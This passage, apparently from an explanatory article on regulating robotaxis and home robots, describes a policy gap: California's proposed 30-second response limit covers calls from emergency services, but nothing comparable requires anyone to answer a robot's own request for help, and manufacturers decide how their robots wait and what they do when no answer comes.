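Another gap arises when the link works but nobody answers. California's proposed 30-second limit applies to calls from emergency services, and the rules described here set no comparable deadline for answering a robotaxi's own request for help. People have even less obligation to answer a home robot that asks a question at three in the morning. Its manufacturer decides how long it waits for an answer and what it does if none comes.
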